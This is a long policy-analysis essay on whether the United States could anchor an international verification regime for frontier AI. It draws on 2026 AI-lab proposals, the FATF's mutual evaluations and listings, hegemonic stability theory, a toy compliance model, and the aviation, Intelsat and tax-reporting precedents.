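# Whether one leading state can anchor a verification regime for frontier AI that other states accept

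## The proposal for a US-led AI body and the precedent behind it

A verification regime for frontier AI would set international rules for the most capable AI models and give outsiders a way to check whether states and companies follow them. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build those models, called on the United States to lead in writing such rules. They disagreed about who should belong to the resulting body and what it could do, but in each version one country would start and then bring in others. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, is a precedent for this approach. It is not based on a treaty, but many states outside it follow its standards.

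Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available, which makes it hard to say in advance what a rule should cover. Verification means that an outsider checks whether a party is keeping its commitments. A lab's published safety test results are unverified until an outsider, such as a government institute, reruns the tests on the same model.

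The leading state (or "hegemon," in political science) is the one with the largest share of the resource that a regime governs. For frontier AI, that is the United States. A leading state anchors a regime if it starts the regime, supplies most of the leverage and carries much of the cost. It can do this without controlling the regime's decisions, though other states may doubt that it will refrain from controlling them.

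### The proposals of 2026

On May 13, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane envisioned a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes China and sets safety standards for nuclear energy. It could be built by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, with the AI safety institutes that other governments were creating. The proposal, as reported, did not specify the body's powers. It was also unclear whether the Trump administration would support the idea, since White House officials had earlier indicated that they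 would reject worldwide governance of AI.

Five weeks later, on June 17, the G7 leaders held a closed-door lunch with technology executives at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed cooperation on "structured access" to frontier models (roughly, access on controlled terms) and on trade in chips and critical components, with China excluded from both. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes this account to an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead role. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for something looser, at least according to the company's own briefing. He wanted a forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, analyze capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate.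 The reports attribute the wish to exclude China to the executives as a group, but the only specific remark to that effect is Amodei's, and it was reported secondhand.

Altman set out OpenAI's version in a Financial Times article on July 1. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes its central proposal, a US-led forum that sets standards, provides expert analysis and "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules." Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman thought the forum could also restrain the labs, which face commercial pressure to race. Later accounts of the article name no excluded country. The article's appeal to the IAEA suggests that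 rivals could take part, since that agency began its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

Access to models had been one of several topics for cooperation at Évian, but Altman made it a reward for compliance. A country that ignored the standards would presumably go without the technology, so somebody would have to judge which countries complied. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the forum as one that certifies countries, but Altman's article did not settle how compliance would be judged. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centers where labs train their models.

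Two weeks after Altman put forward his plan, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a different kind in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The plan is modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight. The United States would take the first step, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the procedure. Labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Formal rules could follow quickly once the testing had proved itself. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that the labs would pay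 for all this and that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests uncovered major risks. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) also reports the power to coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis's plan deals with companies and their models, and would affect foreign states mainly indirectly. Axios noted that the voluntary reviews could become mandatory for market access. Any foreign developer who wanted American customers would then have to comply, regardless of its own government's view. Amodei preferred an ordinary federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the start.

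Domestic and international plans advanced at the same time in September. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the name the labs reportedly chose. Lehane had argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the United States needs credible standards at home to lead abroad, and that compatible international standards should cover when and how development slows or stops.

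OpenAI published its international proposal on September 21 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a process that would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on the safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the UK. The standards could cover how to measure the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. They would not amount to licensing or pre-release approval, and each government would decide whether to write them into its law.

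*OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (eNCA, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the US should lead because the American AI industry is at the technical frontier. The company added that without American leadership, a fragmented and conflict-ridden system would take hold. China is absent from the list of ten, although OpenAI said that the standards should favor no particular country. In separate talks the previous weekend, the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier had already discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026).

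The September plan is less binding than Altman's July plan because governments could choose whether to adopt the standards. It is also closer to how international standards usually work. None of the five proposals explains in any detail how to check whether a *state* is meeting its commitments. The FATF has a procedure for this, which is the main reason to look at it.

### What the FATF does

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and the body took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, counts 40 members in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, including China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The FATF's central text, a set of 40 Recommendations, describes the laws and institutions a country should have. One is a financial intelligence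 unit, a national office that identifies and investigates suspicious financial activity using much the same methods as its counterparts abroad. The Recommendations are addressed to states and affect banks through the national laws that states pass to meet them.

The FATF checks its members by mutual evaluation, in which assessors from other states review one country and the members together adopt the result. The assessors check technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and institutions that the Recommendations require. They also rate effectiveness, meaning whether those laws and institutions work in practice, on 11 outcomes. The FATF may place a country with serious shortcomings on one of two public lists. The grey list covers jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which have agreed to an action plan. The black list covers high-risk jurisdictions, against which the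 FATF asks other states to take protective measures. The FATF itself imposes no fine, but Shankar notes that either listing can reduce the flow of money into a country and damage its economy.

### Where the comparison came from

People who work on AI policy began citing the FATF in 2023, alongside the bodies that oversee civil aviation, nuclear energy and climate science. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote one of the fuller early discussions of the comparison. They described four possible institutions for advanced AI and offered the FATF as a precedent for one of them, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance.

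The proposal follows the FATF mostly in how intrusive its monitoring would be. The least intrusive option on the proposal's scale is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. The most intrusive is for international inspectors to detect and visit large data centers, which partly resembles the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. The FATF falls between the two because it monitors whether jurisdictions have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. This middle level is attractive because states are harder to persuade as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

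Ho and colleagues also considered why a state would join. They argued that many states adopt FATF standards because they see them as being in their own interest. For AI, they added two inducements: access to AI technology or computing resources for participants, and import restrictions on AI from countries without certification. The first is very close to what Altman proposed three years later. They also warned that a small group of like-minded countries can decide faster but may find it harder to enlist others afterwards. That concern applies to the June plan to leave China out.

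Shankar used the FATF for a narrower purpose, as a template for taking the G7's Hiroshima AI Process global. The G7 launched the process in May 2023, and by October it had produced principles and a code of conduct for organizations that build or use advanced AI. China had no part in it. The FATF also began in the G7 but later brought China in. In Shankar's proposal, the new AI safety institutes would play the role of the financial intelligence units, and regional organizations would adapt the standards to local risks. Shankar acknowledged the analogy's limits. Critics have faulted the FATF for piling up requirements and for reacting slowly to new methods of crime. Shankar also thought the FATF's lists would be hard to adapt, because an AI version would have to restrict a country's access to advanced AI or to cloud computing, and the G7 members would first need to align their own policies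 on AI and data protection.

The third source, Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), came out of a workshop the company held for scholars and practitioners of international institutions. It includes a chapter by Christina Parajon Skinner on the FATF and related bodies in financial regulation. In the foreword, Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft conclude that it is better to ask which functions AI needs and which institutions have performed them than to search for the single best analogy. They cite the FATF, along with the aviation and nuclear agencies, for setting common standards and getting countries to implement them consistently. This is good advice, and it is a reason not to borrow the FATF model whole, since a country could copy the Recommendations and the evaluations and still find that the lists have no effect without the dollar behind them.

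*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, cautions more generally that proposals drawing on organizations from decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since. But one change it mentions is a shift in US policy from treaties toward nonbinding agreements, which, if anything, makes the FATF a more apt precedent than the IAEA.

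### The argument in five premises

None of these authors argues step by step from the FATF to a US-anchored AI regime. The strongest version of the argument needs five premises.

1. A leading state can spread standards without a treaty. The FATF's record has to show that American backing helped to carry the Recommendations well beyond the founding members, and that states did not simply arrive at similar laws by themselves.

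2. Evaluation and listing change what states do. Passing a law is cheap. The claim here is that a poor evaluation, or the threat of a list, leads governments to behave differently from how they would have behaved anyway.

3. The leading state has comparable leverage over AI. Leverage is what a state loses if the anchor shuts it out, after counting its alternatives. In finance the loss is access to money and banks; in AI it would be access to models, chips and cloud computing. Ho and colleagues observed that a small number of countries hold the cloud industry and the chip supply chain, which helps the argument, though a small number is still more than one.

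4. Assessors can establish whether a state complies on AI. Reading a country's AI statute is easy enough. Finding out whether a lab there has trained a model it should not have trained is another matter. Ho and colleagues thought that the heavy computing needs of advanced AI might make large projects easier to track, and also recalled that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

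5. Acceptance survives politicization, capture and compliance for show. Politicization means that members decide evaluations or listings by foreign-policy interest and ignore the published criteria. Capture means that the parties under oversight, or a single sponsor, gain lasting control of the rules or the staff. Compliance for show means that states adopt the visible parts of a standard without the conduct it is supposed to produce.

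The argument needs all five, but how it would fail depends on which one is missing. If the United States lacked the leverage, the body could still publish standards, but states would follow only the ones that suited them. If assessors could not tell who complies, the leverage would still influence states, but it would reward good paperwork rather than compliance.

Most critics dispute the fifth premise. They can accept that the United States could spread an AI standard worldwide and that inspectors could check it, and still expect other governments to see the arrangement as a tool of American policy or of three American companies. The circumstances of the Évian lunch gave that expectation some support. It took place days after Washington had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, and PYMNTS noted that Canada and the European countries, the allies a US-led coalition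 would need first, were already trying to depend less on American technology.

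## What it means for one state to anchor a regime

A state that anchors a regime does several jobs. It proposes the rules, mostly by deciding what they will cover and writing the first draft. It supplies leverage by making access to something other states need, such as a market or a technology, conditional on following those rules. It bears costs, including staff, inspections and the business it loses whenever it shuts someone out. It may also accept the rules itself, undergoing the same checks as everyone else and changing its own laws when it fails them.

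Only the last of these is optional, since a state can anchor a regime and still exempt itself. But a government that has to let inspectors into its labs will ask whether the inspectors can visit American labs too, and the answer will affect how long it cooperates.

Anchoring a regime is different from dictating, hosting or holding a veto, though it is easy to confuse with them. A state dictates when it alone sets the rules and decides who has broken them. A host state provides offices and perhaps a secretariat. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has its offices in Paris, but this gives France no special power over a bank in Panama. A state with a veto can block a decision, as any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, but the veto does not make other states obey the decisions that pass.

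The 2026 proposals differ considerably on this measure. OpenAI's September plan would run through an American office but is voluntary, so the United States would be closer to a host than an anchor. The forum Altman proposed in July needs a full anchor, because someone has to control the technology it offers as a reward and be willing to withhold it.

### Why a leading state would take this on

In a 1973 history of the Great Depression, the economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic account of what a leading state must do. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) recounts his argument and the two decades of debate that followed. Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A leader had to keep its market open to imports, lend when other lenders pulled back, provide cash in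 a crisis, set standards for other countries and carry "an undue share of the burdens."

The leader ends up with an undue share of the burden because stability is a public good. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest, so each has a reason to leave the others to provide it. A state with a big enough stake may provide it anyway. Part of what an AI regime provides is also a public good. If tests in California stop a model from helping someone build a pathogen, countries that contributed nothing to the testing are safer too. Access to frontier models is different because Washington can withhold it. Altman's plan in effect has Washington offer that access in return for other states' help in providing the shared safety.

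The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner took up Kindleberger's idea but assumed that a leader acts for itself. It might force markets open for its own security, or threaten to cut off trade until others contributed their share. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated the benevolent version of the theory from the coercive one and challenged an assumption common to both, that states cannot provide the good by acting together. Using simple formal models, Snidal concluded that, contrary to the usual view, a dominant state's decline can leave the group as a whole better off, with the benefits more fairly divided, than it was at the height of that state's power.

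History supports neither version very well. Krasner's theory fit only three of the six periods of trade history he examined, from 1820 to the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the years between the world wars and the postwar Bretton Woods system, and found evidence both for and against the theory. In Cohen's reading, a dominant economy was neither necessary nor sufficient for the rise or fall of these monetary orders. This weakens the claim that an AI regime must have one leader, but leaves open whether having one helps.

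### Whether a regime can outlive its leader

Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory but did not believe it. A small core of states can provide a public good together if each makes its contribution conditional on the others' and can see when one of them stops contributing. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, also pointed out that the theory fails to explain why regimes often change well after the balance of power does. His explanation was that regimes spare their members from negotiating everything from scratch and give them information about one another, so members have reasons to keep a regime going after the state that built it has weakened.

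This matters for AI because the American lead may not last. Gilpin expected rising powers to rewrite the rules as soon as they stood to gain more than they would lose by doing so, which implies that a US-anchored body would survive about as long as the US lead. On Keohane's view, a few years of dominance might be enough to start a regime that outlasts it. The postwar economic institutions have survived, but they are a poor test of the two views because the US declined much less than nearly everyone in the debate had assumed.

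Other states also need a reason to join while the leading state's advantage is at its largest. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* attributes much of the survival of American alliances after the Soviet threat disappeared to the "binding" effect of institutions. The leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return weaker states accept an order that favors the leader and may keep favoring it after its advantage shrinks.

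The bargain should appeal most to weaker states when the gap in power is widest, because they then have the most to fear from being dominated or abandoned. But a promise of restraint is also hardest to believe then. The United States has created many international institutions but has often been reluctant to bind itself tightly to them. Washington's order to Anthropic to cut off foreign users gave other states reason to doubt its restraint.

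### When other states copy the leader

Other states sometimes copy a leading state's rules for their own reasons, so the leader needs neither generosity nor threats. In finance, according to *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001), this depends on whether foreign regulators gain or lose by copying the dominant center, and on whether that center suffers if they don't. These conditions predict whether a rule will spread through markets or through political pressure, and how strong an international body the leader will want.

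Rules on how much capital a bank must hold spread through markets. A bank failure abroad could spread to the United States through loans between banks. But foreign regulators also had a reason to adopt stricter rules, because a bank under looser rules looked like a riskier partner. The American and British authorities agreed on a common standard, and the other big economies in the G-10 soon followed. By 1994, all 129 countries in a Bank for International Settlements survey had some capital requirement, and 92 percent reportedly weighted it by risk in a similar way. International bodies mostly provided training and information.

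Accounting rules spread with even less effort. Foreign companies that wanted to list shares in New York had to use American rules, and many adopted them even though Washington had little at stake. The change could hurt a company's reported results. Daimler-Benz had a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones.

Money laundering was the hard case because strict reporting in the United States made bank secrecy elsewhere more valuable, and the fewer countries that offered secrecy, the better the terms they could get for it. Congress tried to compel cooperation in 1988 with the Kerry Amendment, which told the Treasury to negotiate record-keeping agreements and let the president cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American clearing system. Very little came of it. The Treasury opposed it, and there were fears that other countries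 would retaliate against American banks and that foreigners would build a rival clearing system. Rules did begin to converge after Europe came to agree with the United States and the FATF began applying pressure on behalf of a group of countries, though Simmons describes the progress as hard fought and far from complete.

Simmons also calls dominant financial centers "regulatory anchors," in a narrower sense than the one used here. A large market has little reason to loosen its rules when a small one does, which limits how far competition between markets can weaken regulation.

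AI standards would probably fall on both sides of this divide. A respected test for dangerous capabilities could spread like the capital rules, if customers and insurers came to distrust models that had not passed it. A limit on how large a model labs may train, or on how far they may automate their own research, looks much more like the rules against money laundering, because each country that observes the limit increases what another gains by ignoring it. Simmons makes the same point about economic sanctions, which increase the gains from defying them. These limits are the part of an AI regime that would need an anchor, and they are also where other states give up the most by copying it.

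### When another great power disagrees

Simmons built the framework around one dominant center (or two, counting London). The political scientist Daniel Drezner started from the possibility that the dominant powers want different things. *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, a 2007 essay summarizing his book *All Politics Is Global*, defined the great powers by the size of the markets they regulate. At the time, that meant the United States and the European Union. He argued that effective global rules required agreement between the two, and that their agreement was enough. Weaker states and campaigners could affect the process, but the great powers could always move to a friendlier forum.

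Drezner's typology has four outcomes, which the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) summarizes along these lines:

| Outcome | The great powers | Other states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonized standards | Agree | Mostly go along | Technical management of the internet |
| Club standards | Agree | Resist | Financial codes after the crises of the 1990s |
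| Rival standards | Disagree | Line up behind one or the other | Genetically modified crops |
| Sham standards | Disagree | Want many different things | Free expression across borders |

The founders of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) agreed with one another before they began persuading and pressuring other states. The United States and Europe did not reach such an agreement on genetically modified crops. Neither could change the other's policy, though the United States dominated production and Europe kept tightening its rules, so the rest of the world split between them.

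Whether great powers agree depends largely on adjustment costs, meaning what each would lose by changing its existing rules. Drezner expected these to be highest in mature industries whose workers and owners cannot easily leave, because they fight change hardest. This is weak evidence that frontier AI should be easier to coordinate now than after another decade of national laws and sunk investment. It is weak because adjustment costs also include military advantage, which states may already value more than their companies' earnings.

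Ann Florini, replying to Drezner, objected that China, India and other rising economies would have to become decision-makers too. China already has on AI, since it has its own frontier developers and a huge market. If Washington and Brussels agreed on a standard and Beijing did not, the result could start as a club and turn into rival standards as other states adopted China's. If Brussels objected as well, the likely result would be a declaration that nobody could enforce. Florini also doubted that states have fixed interests. In her example, American policy on intellectual property began with a handful of companies that persuaded their trade negotiators. The AI proposals of 2026 also come from companies.

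### A small model of the choice to comply

A toy calculation helps to show how leverage and verification depend on each other. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose a state has three options. It can comply in full at a cost C, which is everything it gives up by following the rules minus anything it gains. It can comply for show at a smaller cost s, in which case assessors catch it with probability q and the anchor shuts it out, at a loss of L. Or it can refuse openly and lose L for certain. The expected costs are C, s + qL and L, so the state complies in full only if

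C < L and C < s + qL.

The second condition is the same as q > (C − s)/L. If C = 10, s = 2 and L = 30, a state does better by complying fully than by refusing openly. Full compliance also beats compliance for show once q exceeds 8/30, or about 0.27, so assessors must catch slightly more than one faker in four.

If L = 5, the state never complies, however good the assessors are, because it loses less by being shut out than by following the rules. Better detection only moves it from pretending to comply, when q is below 0.6, to refusing, when q is above 0.6.

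Small states without frontier labs tend to have a large L, since they have no substitute for foreign models and chips. Their C may be modest because they have little to restrict. Most would join, but if passing a law and filing reports still costs less than building a working regulator, a small state will stop at the law and the reports unless someone checks.

Middle powers have partial alternatives. With L = 12 and the other numbers unchanged, q has to exceed 0.67, which would be hard for inspectors to achieve in a new field. These states can also deliberately reduce L. When Canada and European countries try to depend less on American technology, they make themselves harder to pressure, whatever their other aims.

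For a rival, L is small and C is probably large, since full compliance could expose military work. To persuade a rival to join, the anchor has to lower C, either by asking for less intrusive checks or by accepting the same checks itself, because better inspectors or a somewhat bigger threat won't be enough. The anchor is then negotiating with another great power, much as Drezner would expect.

A threat is also weaker if states doubt that the anchor will carry it out. If a state thinks the anchor will carry out a threat of 30 only one time in four, the threat is worth 7.5, which is less than the cost of complying. Similar doubt undid the Kerry Amendment. False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply, because a government that expects to be shut out whatever it does has no reason to comply. If the anchor shuts out compliant states with probability f, the detection condition becomes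 q − f > (C − s)/L, so with f = 0.2 and L = 30 assessors must catch 47 percent of fakers instead of 27.

The anchor state's L is close to zero because no one can shut it out. It will follow its own rules only if it gains by doing so, or if it values the consent that other states give in return for its restraint.

### Aviation, satellites and tax

Aviation is the clearest case of a leading state using access to its market to back rules that it did not write alone. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has assessed whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a team of inspectors and a lawyer typically spends a week in the country with a checklist covering eight elements of safety oversight,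 from basic legislation to the handling of known safety problems. The FAA puts a country that falls short on any element in Category 2.

Airlines from a country that the FAA rates Category 2 can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that the FAA reassessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and downgraded it from Category 1, the top rating, which it had held since 1996. By April 2025 Costa Rica was back in Category 1, according to the country list in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). China was also in Category 1, which suggests that friendship with Washington is not the deciding factor. The FAA credits the program with tangible improvements in oversight worldwide but does not compare the countries it assessed with those it did not.

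The United States supplies the leverage here, pays for the inspections and is subject to the same ICAO standards. But it alone judges which countries meet them, so it comes close to dictating the decision that can harm other countries. It needs no new treaty to do this because the 1944 Chicago Convention already requires a country's permission for scheduled flights into its territory. Its influence extends only as far as its market. The FAA can drop a country from the list once that country's airlines no longer serve the United States and its regulator has stopped dealing with the agency.

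*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify national AI rules. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The chip-producing states would still supply the leverage, but they would no longer decide alone which countries qualify.

Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network, is an example of a leading state giving up control of a regime in stages. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the 1960s, European governments considered building a rival system but concluded that they could not because the United States was so far ahead. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never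 fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the United States could then proceed with their votes and no European support.

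The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 percent however much the country used the system, and COMSAT, an American company, had to hand over management. Both sides had expected the American advantage to shrink. The arrangement was close to Ikenberry's bargain, but with a set date for renegotiation. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War motive had gone.

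MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a good model if states want a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant tasks. They do not argue that such a project is desirable. They admit that AI is harder to share than communications satellites were because it has far greater military importance. They also note that the United States now depends on allies for parts of the chip supply chain, which gives those allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964. MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, where he named Intelsat as the preferred model for a project with a monopoly on developing such systems.

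Intelsat is a weak precedent for verification because its members were buying a service together, and a country that wanted satellite telephone calls had no reason to fake its participation. But an AI body could borrow Intelsat's voting scheme and its promise to renegotiate, which would give other states something firmer than American assurances.

In tax reporting, the leading state started a regime and then stayed out of the shared version. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. Banks that refuse face a 30 percent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States. The United States wrote the rule, threatened the penalty and left most of the cost to foreign banks, so it was dictating by the definition above. FATCA worked in the sense that more than a hundred governments made arrangements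 to comply. Five large European countries helped negotiate a model under which banks report to their own government, which passes the data on.

Other states then made the idea reciprocal. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 with G20 backing. Participating governments collect information on foreigners' accounts and exchange it automatically every year. More than a hundred jurisdictions take part, including China, but the United States does not. It sends some data abroad under its FATCA agreements, but less than it receives, and nobody has the leverage to make it do more. People who want to avoid reporting therefore have one more reason to keep their money in American banks, just as strict American rules once made Swiss secrecy more valuable.

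The standard can function without the United States because most of the accounts other governments care about are held elsewhere. An AI regime could begin the same way, with foreign labs reporting to Washington and other states later building a reciprocal version for themselves. But if the United States stayed out, the reciprocal version would not cover most of the labs it was meant to check.

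## How the FATF's standards spread without a treaty

The G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, through one item under the drugs heading of a 56-paragraph economic declaration. They asked it to review what governments were doing to keep drug money out of banks, suggest further steps and report by April 1990. Nobody planned a permanent organization, but members kept extending the task force's mandate until their ministers removed the end date in April 2019.

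The FATF also kept a small secretariat, which grew from three full-time staff to 50 over three decades, according to its *30 Years* (2019). In the same period the FATF went from 16 founding members to a network of 205 jurisdictions committed to its standards. The argument for a US-anchored AI regime starts from the premise that a leading state can spread standards this way, so it matters how much of this growth the United States caused.

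### An American problem and a French invitation

The United States had required banks to identify their customers since 1970 and had made money laundering a crime in 1986, but it could not trace the money abroad. Jakobi (2015), in *Global Networks against Crime*, explains why agreements with individual countries did not help. Foreign governments were reluctant to assist in drug cases after Congress put the death penalty into its 1988 drug law. Some foreign courts turned down American requests, and Congress resisted legal-assistance treaties with Mexico and the Bahamas. Even a working treaty gave Washington little influence over how foreign banks treated their customers.

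So the Americans took the problem to the G7, whose leaders backed a US initiative for a task force on narcotics at Toronto in 1988. A year later France, which held the G7 presidency, formally proposed the FATF, although the Americans had done most of the preparation and had received foreign delegations in Washington. France called the first meeting, and a French official was the FATF's president for its first two years. No American held that post until 1995, and only two of the first thirty presidents were American. The founders also brought in eight countries from outside the G7, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria, whose bank secrecy the new rules would have to overcome.

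The G7 continued to steer the FATF as a group. According to Scherrer (2006), in *Explaining Compliance with International Commitments to Combat Financial Crime*, the G7's finance ministers called on the task force to take up terrorist financing after September 11, 2001. But the detailed plan came from the United States. According to Rodriguez Toribio (2022), in *Shades of (in)formality*, US Treasury secretary Paul O'Neill proposed special recommendations on terrorist financing to an extraordinary plenary. The members adopted eight of them before the meeting ended, seven weeks after the attacks, in informal sessions that left no records.

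The United States chose the FATF's subject, supplied much of the model for its standards and could change its agenda in an emergency. But it still needed other rich countries to treat the project as their own. Congress had earlier tried to force the issue alone, through the Kerry Amendment, with very little effect.

### Who decides

Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the plenary of all members decides by consensus. It adopts the standards, approves the budget, appoints the president and chooses new members. The United States formally has no more power there than Iceland, and either can hold up a decision. Every member pays the same base fee plus an amount based on the OECD's scale of contributions.

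Rodriguez Toribio, who interviewed 21 officials and other insiders, doubts that this equality means much in practice. The FATF's powerful members have agreed to formal rules on technical matters, such as what the standards cover and how to monitor them, but have kept decision-making and membership informal so that they can control the organization with fewer constraints. Consensus also means that no majority can outvote Washington, and an anchor state may need no other formal protection.

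### From a recommendation to a bank counter

The rule that a bank must know who its customer is went through several stages before it reached most of the world's banks.

1. **A national rule.** The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 introduced customer identification. The 1986 law then told the chairman of the Federal Reserve to raise money laundering with other central banks.

2. **A statement by regulators.** The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors coordinate, was reluctant at first. In 1988 it issued a statement on the importance of knowing the customer, which Jakobi reports that the American representatives had drafted.

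3. **A recommendation.** In 1990 the FATF recommended that countries ban anonymous accounts and have banks identify clients from a reliable document. Governments could do this by law or regulation, or even leave it to an agreement among the banks.

4. **Regional law.** In 1991 the European Community adopted a directive that required identification when a customer opened an account, and for one-off transactions of 15,000 ecus or more. (The ecu was the forerunner of the euro.) Rodriguez Toribio considers this first directive more symbolic than practical.

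5. **Domestic law.** Britain carried out the directive through its Money Laundering Regulations 1993, which took effect the following April. Running a financial business without the required procedures became a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

6. **The bank.** Staff had to ask for the passport and keep a copy. A former official of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development told Rodriguez Toribio that European banks in the mid-1990s found the subject deeply boring and did not want to implement the rules. It took years of training, and the risk of fines, to change that.

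The FATF then checks the result by mutual evaluation and revises the rule, which starts the process again. It overhauled the Recommendations in 1996, 2003 and 2012. The 2003 version required banks to find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and since 2012 countries have had to put the basic duty to identify customers into law rather than rely on an agreement among banks.

Some states would have adopted these rules without the FATF. By the FATF's account, 19 members already made their banks report suspicious transactions in 1994, two years before it made reporting mandatory. For the founders, the Recommendations were partly a record of existing practice. The evidence that the FATF changed what states did is stronger beyond the founders. In 2015 it examined the laws on terrorist financing in nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 of them passed new legislation to fix the gaps. It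 is unlikely that so many governments acted by coincidence, though that year's terrorist attacks and the UN Security Council were also pushing them to act.

### Beyond the members

Most of those jurisdictions have never been FATF members. They belong to one of nine regional bodies, which the FATF's members helped to set up and pay for. Caribbean governments met in Aruba in 1990 and agreed to propose the 40 Recommendations at home, along with extra ones written for the region. Their regional body followed in 1992 with support from the United States, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Jakobi found that for many years each of these donors gave more than a member's fee. Australia gave similar support to the Asia/Pacific group, which FATF members wanted partly to bring the region's offshore financial centers under the rules.

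Countries in a regional body endorse the Recommendations and are evaluated by the same method as full members. They can speak and defend themselves in the plenary, but they have no part in the decision. In June 2026, the FATF (2026) launched a consultative group for the chairs of the regional bodies and continued a guest scheme that lets Jamaica and Nigeria attend as individual countries. Both measures give non-members more opportunity to be heard, but only members take part in the consensus.

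The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank gave the FATF's standards some of the legitimacy that the FATF itself lacked. Both had mostly stayed out of work on money laundering in the 1990s. A World Bank official told Rodriguez Toribio that people at the Bank then considered it outside the scope of development. After September 11, the two institutions helped to write a common evaluation method, included it in their joint reviews of countries' financial systems and trained officials in poorer states. Their involvement also addressed some of the anger over the first black list, in 2000, for which the FATF's members had graded countries that had never agreed to its rules.

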